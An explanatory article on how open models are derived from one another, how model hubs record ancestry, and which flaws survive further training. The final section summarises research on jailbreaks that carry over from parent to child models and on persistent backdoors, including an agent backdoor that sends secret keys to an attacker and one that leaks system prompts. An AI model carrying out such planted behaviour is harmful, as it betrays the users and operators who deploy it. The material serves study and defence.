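# Lineage and trust in merged models, adapters and community fine-tunes

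## How models are derived from other models

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A language model might have 8 billion weights, most of them arranged in matrices, and it produces text by multiplying its input through those matrices layer after layer. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps, each of which slightly improves the model's predictions on the training data. The first and usually most expensive stage is pretraining, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabeled data. A base model is a model pretrained from random initial weights.

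Few developers can pay for pretraining, and few need to, because once a developer publishes the weights of a base model, anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them. Much of this sharing happens on model hubs, public sites where people upload and download models. The largest is Hugging Face, which held 1.86 million models when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped it. Civitai, another hub, specializes in image models.

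A derived model is any model that someone has made from the weights of another. The model directly built on is its parent, the new model is the child, and two children of one parent are siblings. A model's lineage is the full line of models and operations from which it descends. Laufer and colleagues sort the links between parents and children on Hugging Face into four kinds: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations. (Pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller, also produces derived models.)

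### Full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, with the parent's weights as the starting point. A company might fine-tune a general language model on legal questions and answers, for example. In full fine-tuning, the training procedure is free to move every weight. If W stands for the parent's weights and W′ for the child's, the weight change is the difference between them, taken weight by weight:

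ΔW = W′ − W

The merging literature calls this difference a task vector, a term from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues' *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They showed that the weight change can be scaled, added and subtracted. Adding λΔW to the parent gives the child when λ is 1 and leaves the parent unchanged when λ is 0. A negative λ moves the parent away from what the child learned. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the weight change from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. That model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 16.4 to 16.9. The same weight change can therefore add a behavior to a model or reduce it.

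Weight changes are also small. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that fine-tuning usually moves a weight by no more than 0.002, whereas continued pretraining on large amounts of new data can quickly move weights by around 0.03. Much of the change from fine-tuning is redundant. They deleted 90% of the individual changes at random, and 99% in the largest models, then enlarged the rest to compensate, with little loss of performance. But deleting only 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves ruined the model. Nearly everything that makes a fine-tuned model work therefore comes from the original model, which the person who fine-tuned it may know very little about.

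### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning produces a child as large as its parent. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, that means another 350 GB for every variant. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the parent's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person training the adapter chooses r, called the rank, and usually sets it very low. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter stores 131,072 numbers for this matrix, or 1/128 of the full count.

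Training fewer numbers restricts how the weights can change. Full fine-tuning can change each of the 16.8 million numbers separately, while every column of BA must be a weighted sum of the same 16 columns of B. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a model to a new task requires only these restricted changes, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. Training starts with B at zero, so the child begins as an exact copy of the parent. The method also multiplies BA by a constant, α/r, which anyone working with the files needs to know to reconstruct the true weight change.

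Hu and colleagues cut the stored file for a GPT-3 variant from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank-4 adapters on only two types of weight matrix. Storing a hundred variants then takes about 354 GB, including the base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

People share LoRA adapters in two forms. The first is the small adapter file alone, which the user must add to a base model. The second is a full-size model, for which the maker computes W + BA once and uploads the result. This full-size model runs exactly as fast as its parent and looks like any other fine-tune, but its weights retain a trace of its origin. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) points out that each layer differs from the parent's by a matrix of rank at most r, the adapter's rank, and that two siblings made with ranks r₁ and r₂ differ from each other by rank at most r₁ + r₂.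 Someone who has both sets of weights can check for this by subtracting one from the other and computing the rank of the difference in each layer.

### Merging

A merge is a model made by combining the weights of two or more models, usually without further training. Merging requires no training data or graphics processors, and free toolkits such as MergeKit let hobbyists do it.

The simplest method is averaging. Task arithmetic, from Ilharco and colleagues, goes back to the common parent and adds up the weight changes of its children, scaled by a factor λ:

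merged weights = W + λ(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + …)

Take a single weight that stands at 0.50 in the parent, 0.60 in one child and 0.46 in another. Averaging the children gives (0.60 + 0.46) / 2 = 0.53. The two weight changes are +0.10 and −0.04, so task arithmetic with λ = 1 gives 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.56. With λ = 0.5 it gives 0.53 again, since averaging is just the special case in which λ is one divided by the number of children. (Real weights and changes are much smaller than these.)

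The two children in this example change the weight in opposite directions, and such conflicts become more common as the number of models grows. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) proposes dropping the smallest changes in each model, picking the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averaging only the changes in that direction. Here, that would keep the +0.10, discard the −0.04 and give 0.60. DARE, from Yu and colleagues, deletes a random share p of each model's changes before the merge and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). This reduces the number of conflicts while keeping the expected change the same.

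Merging can preserve most of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model separately on eight tasks, then added the resulting weight changes together in every combination. Merges of two tasks kept on average 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy, while the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

All of these methods normally need models with a shared ancestor. Merging combines weights that occupy the same position in each model, which makes sense only if those weights do the same job. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why this fails for independent models, meaning models trained from separate random initial weights, even if on the same data. Reordering the hidden units within a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. A layer of n units therefore has n!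 equivalent orderings, and each independent model settles into an arbitrary one, so averaging two independent models mixes unrelated parts. Models derived from the same parent avoid this problem because they keep the parent's ordering.

The distance between two models' weights also affects how well they merge. For two models that have each finished training, Song and Zheng give a bound: the error of the averaged model exceeds the mean error of the two by at most (L/8) times the squared distance between their weights, where L measures how sharply the error surface can curve. The bound is tight for siblings, whose weights are close together, but guarantees almost nothing for independent models, whose weights are far apart. Independent models can be realigned before a merge, but the methods above all assume a common starting point and identical architectures. A successful merge is therefore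 some evidence, though hardly proof, that the parent models are related.

### Quantization

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing its weights at lower numerical precision. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, takes up 14.96 GiB (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*). Many laptops don't have that much memory free.

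The principle is rounding to a grid. The software divides the weights into small blocks, often of 32, and picks a scale s for each block. It divides every weight w in the block by s, rounds the result to a whole number q, and stores only q and the scale. To run the model, it multiplies back:

q = round(w / s), restored weight = s × q

Four bits allow 16 values of q, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7, and anything outside that range is set to the nearest end. At a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.53 is stored as 5 and restored as 0.50, while a weight of 0.56 is stored as 6 and restored as 0.60. Some formats also store an offset, which shifts the grid for blocks whose weights do not center on zero.

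Each additional bit roughly halves the spacing of the grid. Kurt found that the smallest 3-bit version of the Llama model, 77% smaller than the original, scored 68.3 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, down from the original's 77.6. A slightly larger 3-bit version, 73% smaller than the original, scored 74.1.

The steps of a 4-bit grid are large compared with the changes fine-tuning makes to weights. In a block whose largest weight is 0.1, the steps are about 0.013, more than six times the 0.002 that Yu and colleagues give as the usual limit on how much fine-tuning changes a weight. If the scale stays the same, most weights in such a block will round to the same value as in the parent.

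Anyone who browses a hub will meet a handful of format names:

- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Codes in the file name give the precision. Q4_0 and Q8_0 are simple 4-bit and 8-bit grids. Q4_K_M is a newer 4-bit scheme that groups weights into blocks of 256 with smaller blocks inside them, and it comes to about 4.5 bits per weight once one counts the scales.
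- GPTQ rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the columns still to come so as to cancel the error.
- AWQ runs the model on sample data to find the parts of each matrix that matter most, and rescales them before rounding to protect them.
- BitsAndBytes is a software library. Its 4-bit format, NF4, spaces the grid points for weights that follow a bell curve, as *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

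*Quantize with Confidence?* (Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo, 2026) describes 4-bit precision as the most widely adopted setting in practice. The designers of the Q4_K family of 4-bit formats never explicitly explained the reasoning behind it, according to *Llamas on the Web* (2026), and information about these formats spreads mainly through code and discussion threads.

The person who quantizes a model often has no connection to the person who trained it. Afrin and colleagues mention one Hugging Face account, TheBloke, that offers thousands of quantized models. A user who downloads from such an account relies on both the person who quantized the model and the person who trained it, and usually on others as well.

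### A family tree and its last descendant

This invented example combines the operations. A company pretrains a base model, Tamarack. A legal publisher fine-tunes it into Tamarack-Law. An anonymous user trains a LoRA adapter for friendlier conversation, adds it to the model's weights, and uploads the result as Tamarack-Chat. A hobbyist averages Tamarack-Law and Tamarack-Chat and calls the merge Tamarack-Counsel. A fifth party uploads a 4-bit copy of the merge, which a small law office downloads. The last column follows the weight from the merging example, with a grid step of 0.1.

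| Model | Operation | Parents | One weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamarack | pretraining | none | 0.50 |
| Tamarack-Law | full fine-tuning | Tamarack | 0.60 |
| Tamarack-Chat | LoRA, folded in | Tamarack | 0.46 |
| Tamarack-Counsel | merging by average | Tamarack-Law, Tamarack-Chat | 0.53 |
| Tamarack-Counsel-Q4_0 | quantization | Tamarack-Counsel | 0.50 |

Both fine-tunes changed this weight, but rounding has returned it to its original value. Elsewhere in the model, rounding will exaggerate a change instead, and across billions of weights much of the pattern of changes survives.

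A family tree is the graph that links a base model to its descendants, with an arrow from each parent to each child. In the strict definition of Horwitz and colleagues, every model except the root has exactly one parent. Merges break this rule. Tamarack-Counsel has two parents, so its graph is not a tree, although the arrows still never form a loop. Laufer and colleagues show the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, with 147 models over five generations. The base model has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantizations. Two of the fine-tunes have children of their own, but none of the quantizations do, and these are the versions that fit on an ordinary laptop.

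The law office now has two questions to answer. What did the last model inherit, and how could a user know?

A model derived from another inherits useful skills and may also inherit errors, biases and license terms. The most worrying thing it can inherit is a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when a chosen condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger may be a rare phrase in a prompt or, in NIST's example for image models, a square of white pixels. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behavior appears. If testers put the trigger into 200 prompts and the planted behavior follows in 184, the rate is 92%. They usually test prompts without the trigger too, because a backdoor that activates at random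 is easy to notice.

If the anonymous maker of Tamarack-Chat had planted a backdoor, the hobbyist and the uploader of the 4-bit copy would have passed it on in good faith. NIST warns that backdoors in pretrained models can persist after downstream users fine-tune them, and even after further safety training. In the Tamarack family, the backdoor would have had to survive the averaging of the model's weights with those of a clean sibling, and then quantization, which rounds every weight. Either step might weaken it, though an attacker can also prepare a model so that the planted behavior appears only after quantization.

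How much the law office can find out depends on its access. In security research, a white-box attacker knows everything about a system, including its training data, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between. For questions of lineage, the terms are narrower: white-box access means access to the weights, gray-box access means access to output probabilities only, and black-box access means access to generated text only. The office has white-box access to Tamarack-Counsel-Q4_0 because the file is on its own computer. It can compare that file with Tamarack and Tamarack-Law, whose weights are public. If the anonymous user has since deleted Tamarack-Chat, the office cannot compare the file with that model.

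## How model hubs record ancestry and where the record fails

Before the law office can compare its file with an ancestor, it has to identify the ancestors. The obvious place to look is the page it downloaded the file from. On Hugging Face, that page displays a model card, a text file that describes the model and can open with metadata, short labeled entries that software can read. The `base_model` entry names the model's parent, but the uploader can leave it blank. Most large studies of how open models descend from one another rely on this entry.

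### What the record contains

The entry gives the name of the parent model's repository, the folder on the hub that contains its files. For a merge, it gives a list of names. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the hub then infers how the child relates to the parent: fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized. Uploaders can also set the relation by hand. The hub shows the parent on the child's page and lets users search for all models derived from a given model. OpenCSG's *Model Tree* describes much the same arrangement on another hub.

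The "base model" field records the model the uploader started from, even if that model is itself a fine-tune. The documentation's example is Zephyr-7B-beta, a fine-tune of Mistral-7B. An uploader who starts from Zephyr but takes "base model" to mean the original pretrained model will enter Mistral-7B by mistake.

Software fills in part of the card. Many training libraries add metadata when a user uploads a model, and Laufer and colleagues found the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in the cards of about 30% of derived models. They found it only on fine-tunes and adapters, so people who merge or quantize models probably get less help. Hugging Face advises anyone who uploads a quantized copy to link it to the original through `base_model`, but the whole card is optional, according to the company's *Building a model card*. In *Add base_model metadata*, a Hugging Face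 employee, davanstrien, proposed the missing entry for another user's model, and the user accepted it. The company also ran a volunteer sprint to add such entries by hand, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

A model's configuration file can contain a less visible trace of its parent. The file lists the model's dimensions, and Hugging Face's standard software needs it to load the weights. It often also includes the location from which someone loaded the parent. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot whose file points to `microsoft/DialoGPT-small`, which identifies the parent. But the file for a 4-bit copy of BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model, points to `/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x`, a temporary folder on somebody's computer. They searched both the configuration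 files and the cards of 317,133 language models and found some candidate for a parent in 93% of them. After they discarded candidates that matched no public model in their dataset, they had 150,951 pairs of parent and child, which would cover less than half of the models even if every pair had a different child.

Merges can come with a better record. MergeKit users write a configuration file, called a recipe, that lists the models to combine, the share of each and the merge method. Some people publish the recipe with the merge, though nothing obliges them to. A recipe for Tamarack-Counsel would list Tamarack-Law and Tamarack-Chat at 0.5 each, whereas the `base_model` entry has no place for proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir checked published recipes against estimates they computed from the weights. For one merge, the estimated shares came within 0.011 of the published ones. For another, whose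 mix changed from layer to layer, the estimates followed the published curve closely, with a correlation of 0.999.

On May 28, 2026, Hugging Face added a "Base only" switch to its model listing (*Filter Models page by Base Models only*, 2026). The switch hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantization. Another filter does the reverse and can list, for example, every adapter on the hub. If the hub has no sign that a model has a parent, the "Base only" switch will presumably still show it as a base model.

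### What studies of the record have found

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on the hub on February 28, 2026, in *Learning From the Best*. Bin Adil and Aamir put the number at 2.9 million in July. The main studies of ancestry describe the hub in 2025, when it was smaller.

Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from the parent tags. In the tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, many of the descendants came from outside developers and appear only because those developers declared a parent. Two of the fine-tunes had children of their own, and one had many more descendants than the other, so a flaw in it could have spread much further. Some trees on the hub are nearly 40 generations deep, but long lines are uncommon. The study counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, but only 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four.

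Laufer and colleagues also compared the metadata of related models. They turned each model's metadata, including tags for task, language and license, into a list of term frequencies, gave rare terms more weight, and measured how similar the lists were. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two siblings were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. Random changes would produce the opposite result. If one child differs from its parent in three tags and its sibling differs in four others, the siblings differ from each other in seven. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if their metadata tends to change in the same ways. The study found that fine-tunes tend to list fewer languages than their parents, shift toward English, and often have a looser license.

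This result concerns only descriptions. It does not imply that siblings' weights are closer to each other than to the parent's, and the rank bounds for LoRA siblings suggest the opposite. Some of the resemblance may come from automatic tagging, because a popular training library will write the same tags on every model it uploads.

Model cards tend to get shorter with each generation, even though models further from their root have more history to explain. In the study, 67% of models had a card, and the median card was about 238 words long. A child model's card was on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half the length.

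*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single graph of all models, with an arrow for every operation that turns one set of weights into another. Its first version covers about 63,000 models in 28 separate groups, with more than 65,000 arrows. If every model had at most one parent, there would be fewer arrows than models, so at least 2,000 arrows must come from merges. Merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. Merged language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, as measured by the downloads of their descendants. Quantized copies made up less than 0.15% of vision models but a large share of language models. Adapters became more common over time. About half of the models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image generator, used them, compared with the overwhelming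 majority of those derived from Flux, a newer one.

Horwitz and colleagues report in their atlas that more than half of all models have no model card (more than 60% in one passage), whereas Laufer and colleagues found that a third had none. The two teams may have defined a card differently, since the shortest one that Laufer and colleagues accepted had 11 characters.

Model counts are a poor measure of use, because most repositories attract few downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed the hub's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They found the hub's metadata often incomplete, so they paid annotators to trace ancestry by reading the cards, papers and code of 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. These models account for 49.6% of all downloads. By this count, 7% of downloads went to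 models two or more derivations deep. Tamarack-Counsel-Q4_0 is three steps from its base model but is not popular enough to be in the sample. Hobbyist merges like it rarely are, so the 7% figure applies to the most downloaded models and could be quite wrong for the rest.

The last step in a model's lineage is often repackaging. Three accounts that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats (`lmstudio-community`, `comfy` and `mlx-community`) received over 22% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Their users depend on the repackager to link back to the original model.

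### Blank entries

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the best current measure of how often ancestry is recorded in *TensorDex*. They wanted to save disk space by storing each fine-tune as a difference from its parent, which requires knowing the parent. They examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable base-model metadata in 25.8%. Horwitz and colleagues had reported less than 30% a year earlier, so coverage does not seem to have improved as the hub grew.

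Popular models are more likely to have an entry, but 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads had none. Among models below the 40th percentile, the share without one stayed above 88%.

Some of these blanks are correct, because a base model has no parent to name, but it is hard to tell how many. Lan and colleagues estimate that 99.6% of all models are fine-tunes, which would mean that almost every blank is an omission. That estimate is probably too high. In the January 2025 snapshot that Ajibode and colleagues used, 48,168 models, or 9% of those with a task label, were for reinforcement learning, and people often train such models from scratch to play a game or steer a simulated robot. Even with a generous allowance for these models, omissions must greatly outnumber true base models.

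Records often omit the operation as well as the parent. Ajibode and colleagues searched configuration files, tags and model names for words such as "merged", "lora" and "4bit", and could identify the operation in 47% of cases. Model names informally record much of this information, and one name can mention several operations. `DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-bnb-4bit`, for example, is a quantized copy of a model that DeepSeek trained to imitate a larger one. A record that allows one relation per model can include only the last of these steps.

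Any tree drawn from the record gives a minimum count of a model's descendants. The Granite tree has 147 declared members, but it omits any fine-tune of Granite whose creator left the ancestry entry blank, along with all descendants of that fine-tune. Researchers have built algorithms that infer missing links from metadata or model weights, but the results are estimates.

### Entries that mislead

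A completed entry can be wrong. Lan and colleagues warn that users frequently copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that misstate the true lineage. A person who starts a new card from an old one may forget to change the parent. No one appears to have measured how often this happens, because counting wrong entries requires knowing the right ones from some other source. To test their tool on 15 models, Bin Adil and Aamir used technical reports, release notes and other documents from the organizations that made the models. Ajibode and colleagues saw no discrepancies where both the card and the configuration file named a parent, but the two entries can share an origin, in which case they will agree even if both are wrong.

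A subtler error is to name the root model instead of the immediate parent. Suppose the person who quantized Tamarack-Counsel lists Tamarack as the base model. That is loosely true, but the hub will show a simple quantized copy of a well-known company's model. The record will omit the legal fine-tune, the chat adapter and the merge, along with the anonymous user who made the adapter, whom the law office most needs to know about. Such errors also make family trees look shallower than they are.

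Knowing only the original pretrained model behind a group of variants can waste storage space. Lan and colleagues saved 29% of the space when they stored five variants of Qwen2.5-3B, an Alibaba language model, as differences from the pretrained original. They saved 47% when they paired each variant with its closest relative.

Merges can also lose parents because the entry accepts a list that the hub cannot check for completeness. If the hobbyist lists Tamarack-Law and forgets Tamarack-Chat, the merge may well look like an ordinary fine-tune of Tamarack-Law, since merges on the hub are supposed to list two or more models. Researchers sometimes drop parents too. When Laufer and colleagues measured the depth of family trees, they kept only the first-listed parent of each merge, because a tree allows at most one parent per model.

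The record can also fail when the uploader has done everything right. The entry identifies the parent by name, without a version number or a hash (a code computed from a file's contents, which changes whenever the file does). Package managers such as npm, by contrast, record which version of a component a program needs. If Tamarack's owner retrains the model and uploads the new weights under the old name, the cards of all its children will point to weights that the children were not made from. If the owner deletes the repository, the cards will point to nothing. An owner can use an optional entry, `new_version`, to direct users to a successor in a different repository, but this does not help when weights are replaced under the same name without notice. The large studies do not show how common deletion is. Longpre and colleagues, for example, could include only models that were still public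 when they collected their data.

Re-uploads cause a different problem. The hub's four relations do not include a plain copy, so a person who uploads someone else's model unchanged has no accurate option to choose. Such copies can be very popular. Longpre and colleagues ranked the most downloaded models created on the hub between August 2024 and August 2025, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, appears twice, once as an "archive". Both repositories must be re-uploads, and together they received 3.5% of that year's downloads. People who fine-tune a copy will name it as the parent, and unless its uploader has linked it to the original, the hub will show one family as two.

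### What a declared parent can establish

A completed entry proves only that someone who controls the page, or a program acting for them, entered a name. The hub does not check the name against the weights, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out. Most uploaders have no reason to lie, and an honest link brings them visitors from the parent's page. But the record is least reliable for tampered and copied models, where users need it most. Someone distributing a tampered model can gain the same visitors by claiming a trusted parent, and someone passing off a competitor's model as original will leave the entry blank.

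Three-quarters of ancestry entries are blank, so a blank entry is no evidence that a model is independent.

Even a correct and complete lineage leaves out what each step did to the model. "Fine-tune" can mean a week of training on court judgments or an hour of training on examples that contain a backdoor trigger. The training data would help to tell these apart, but Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and publicly available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. For derived models, they counted only the data used in the derivation, which a user cannot look up on the parent's card.

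The law office can still use the model card of Tamarack-Counsel-Q4_0 as a list of candidate ancestors. If the card names Tamarack-Law and Tamarack-Chat, the office knows which files to download and compare with its own.

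## Which flaws and backdoors survive further fine-tuning

Even if the model card is right and the law office knows every ancestor of its file, it still needs to know which flaws those ancestors passed on. The legal publisher fine-tuned Tamarack on clean data, which sometimes removes flaws in the original model. Whether it does depends on the kind of flaw and, if someone planted it, on how much effort they put into making it last.

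### Why a child keeps most of its parent's behavior

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little, so most of the parent's computation carries over. It also adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on its own training data. If that data never triggers a behavior, the training does nothing directly to remove it.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, express this as a formula. The gradient of a loss, or prediction error, is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise that loss fastest. Each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. For a model with a backdoor, let the backdoor loss measure how unlikely the planted response is when the trigger appears. After one step of clean training:

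new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (G_b · G_c)

Here η is the step size, G_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and G_c is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If the product is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the backdoor is unchanged. The formula covers a single small step, and the gradients change over thousands of steps, so it cannot predict the final result. It does show that clean training removes a backdoor only as a side effect.

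The same reasoning applies to weaknesses that nobody planted.

### Weakness to adversarial prompts

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets one to comply anyway. The parent's weights are often public while the child's are private, so an attacker might prepare a jailbreak on the parent and use it on a child they have never seen. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *One Leak Away*. They fine-tuned eight public chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families, with roughly 7 to 13 billion weights, each on five ordinary datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics. Their attack searches for text to append to a harmful request, guided by patterns in the parent's internal activity that predict which prompts will carry over to its children.

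A prompt counted as a success only if it worked on both parent and child. Over 100 harmful requests, the average success rate ranged from 63% for the children of Llama-2-13B to 89% for the children of DeepSeek-7B. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an older and widely used method, reached 9% to 40% when run on the parent. Even with direct access to the child's weights, it did worse in all eight families than the new method did using only the parent. Without any attack, the children refused almost every request.

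The weakness also survived other ways of deriving a model. Among children fine-tuned on one of the general instruction datasets, success rates were 66%–85% for LoRA fine-tunes and 57%–82% for 4-bit copies. Further training on human preferences, which developers use to make models safer, lowered the rates to 54%–76%.

Inheritance explains only part of this. Jailbreak prompts prepared on an unrelated model often worked too, in many combinations more than 60% of the time, and prompts from Qwen-7B worked better on models derived from DeepSeek than on those derived from Qwen. Transfer was usually strongest within a family, but unrelated chat models evidently share some weaknesses, so a jailbreak that works on two models is poor evidence that they are related.

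The family matters more in merged models. For *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with the first, fine-tuned six chat models on the same five datasets. They searched for a single piece of text that would work as an attack across a whole family of merges. They prepared each attack on a merge of three of a model's fine-tunes and tested it on a merge of the other two, so the attacker had seen neither the target nor its parents. Average success rates ranged from 61% to 89%, while the merges refused every harmful request sent without the added text. Success rates were much lower when the attack and the target came from different families. The merge method made little difference, with rates from 58% to 68% across six methods at full 16-bit precision.

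Zhe and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the shared ancestor. But the separate fine-tunes were substantially less vulnerable to this attack than their merges, so merging must also contribute.

Existing defenses did little in either study. Filters for unnatural text had no effect. Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered the attack success rate from 76% to 68% for models fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B, and a merge method designed for safety lowered it from 66% to 63% for Llama-2-7B merges.

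Tan and colleagues propose a defense in which the developer secretly reorders the parent's hidden units and rescales parts of its attention layers, which relate words to one another, before fine-tuning. Neither step changes the model's outputs. In the four families they tested, the defense cut success rates to between 18% and 31%. This result is puzzling because, until fine-tuning begins, the altered copy responds to every prompt, including jailbreaks, exactly as the original does. Any protection must therefore come from fine-tuning affecting the altered copy differently than it would the original. The defense needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

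### Planted backdoors

Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed in 2020 that an attacker could poison a pretrained language model's weights with a backdoor that survived the victim's fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that planted behaviors could also survive safety training, whether by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that bring out bad behavior and train the model not to produce it. Adversarial training may even have taught those models to recognize their triggers better, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

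*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that representative attacks lose 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning, but its detailed results vary far more than that. The researchers planted backdoors in three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, that made the model decline to answer when the trigger appeared in a sentiment-classification question. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the same task. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after this first round.

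| Kind of backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 100 → 70 | 46 → 0 | 87 → 4 |
| Trigger optimized for strength at release | 100 → 91 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 77 |
| Direct edit to the weights | 69 → 48 | 53 → 54 | 49 → 53 |
| Trigger optimized for persistence | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

After a second round, on code and mathematics, the triggers in the second row worked between 15% and 29% of the time, while those in the last row stayed at 99% or 100%. The last row's design, P-Trojan, uses a trigger whose backdoor gradient points in a similar direction to the clean task's gradient. This makes the product in the formula above positive, so clean training on that task reinforces the backdoor.

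This persistence depended partly on the second round's training data, into which Cui and colleagues mixed clean sentiment examples, as developers often do to stop a model from forgetting an earlier skill. When they left these out for the 1.5-billion-weight model, the attack success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 94% after the first round to 81%. Mixing in clean examples to preserve the skill therefore also helps preserve the backdoor. With the backdoor, this model was also visibly worse at mathematics, solving 41% of the problems, compared with 59% for a model without one. A detector that examines internal activity caught 99% of the inputs containing the trigger, though it also flagged 10% of clean ones.

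Zhan and colleagues tested larger models and a more damaging backdoor. They used coding agents, which are models that read files and run commands to fix software. The backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server when it read a certain comment in a source file. They planted the backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, then trained each as an unsuspecting developer might, first on examples of successful repairs and then with reinforcement learning on new repair tasks.

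The first stage accounted for most of the reduction in attack success, which fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning left it at 7%, 20% and 8%, changes too small to be meaningful with 100 test cases. With the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, attack success in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Further training on the repair examples reduced the remaining attack success in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

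They then strengthened the backdoors before release by making the planted response more likely and aligning its gradient with that of ordinary repair work. The attacker needed only other examples of the same kind of task, not the developer's data. After both stages, 76% of attacks still succeeded on the 7-billion model, 36% on the largest and 22% on the smallest. But planting the ordinary backdoor had already cut the share of benchmark tasks the largest model could solve from 34% to 7%, a drop that a developer who compared it with the original would surely notice.

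Some backdoors are triggered by the length of the input, so the text itself can be entirely ordinary. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, one such backdoor made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from whoever operates it. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as one fine-tuned from a clean parent (91.55% against 91.68%). A defender who suspects a length trigger can test the model with similar inputs of different lengths, but many existing tests look only for suspicious words.

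A backdoor can also change without disappearing. Huang and colleagues studied a defense in which the defender, not knowing the original trigger, plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping that the first goes with it. This is a deliberate intervention, so the rates do not apply to ordinary fine-tuning. In 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In others the first survived intact or in part. In still others it was rerouted, meaning that the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. (The paper gives 19 rerouted, 10 partial and 15 persistent. These add up to 44, so they are probably percentages of the experiments.)

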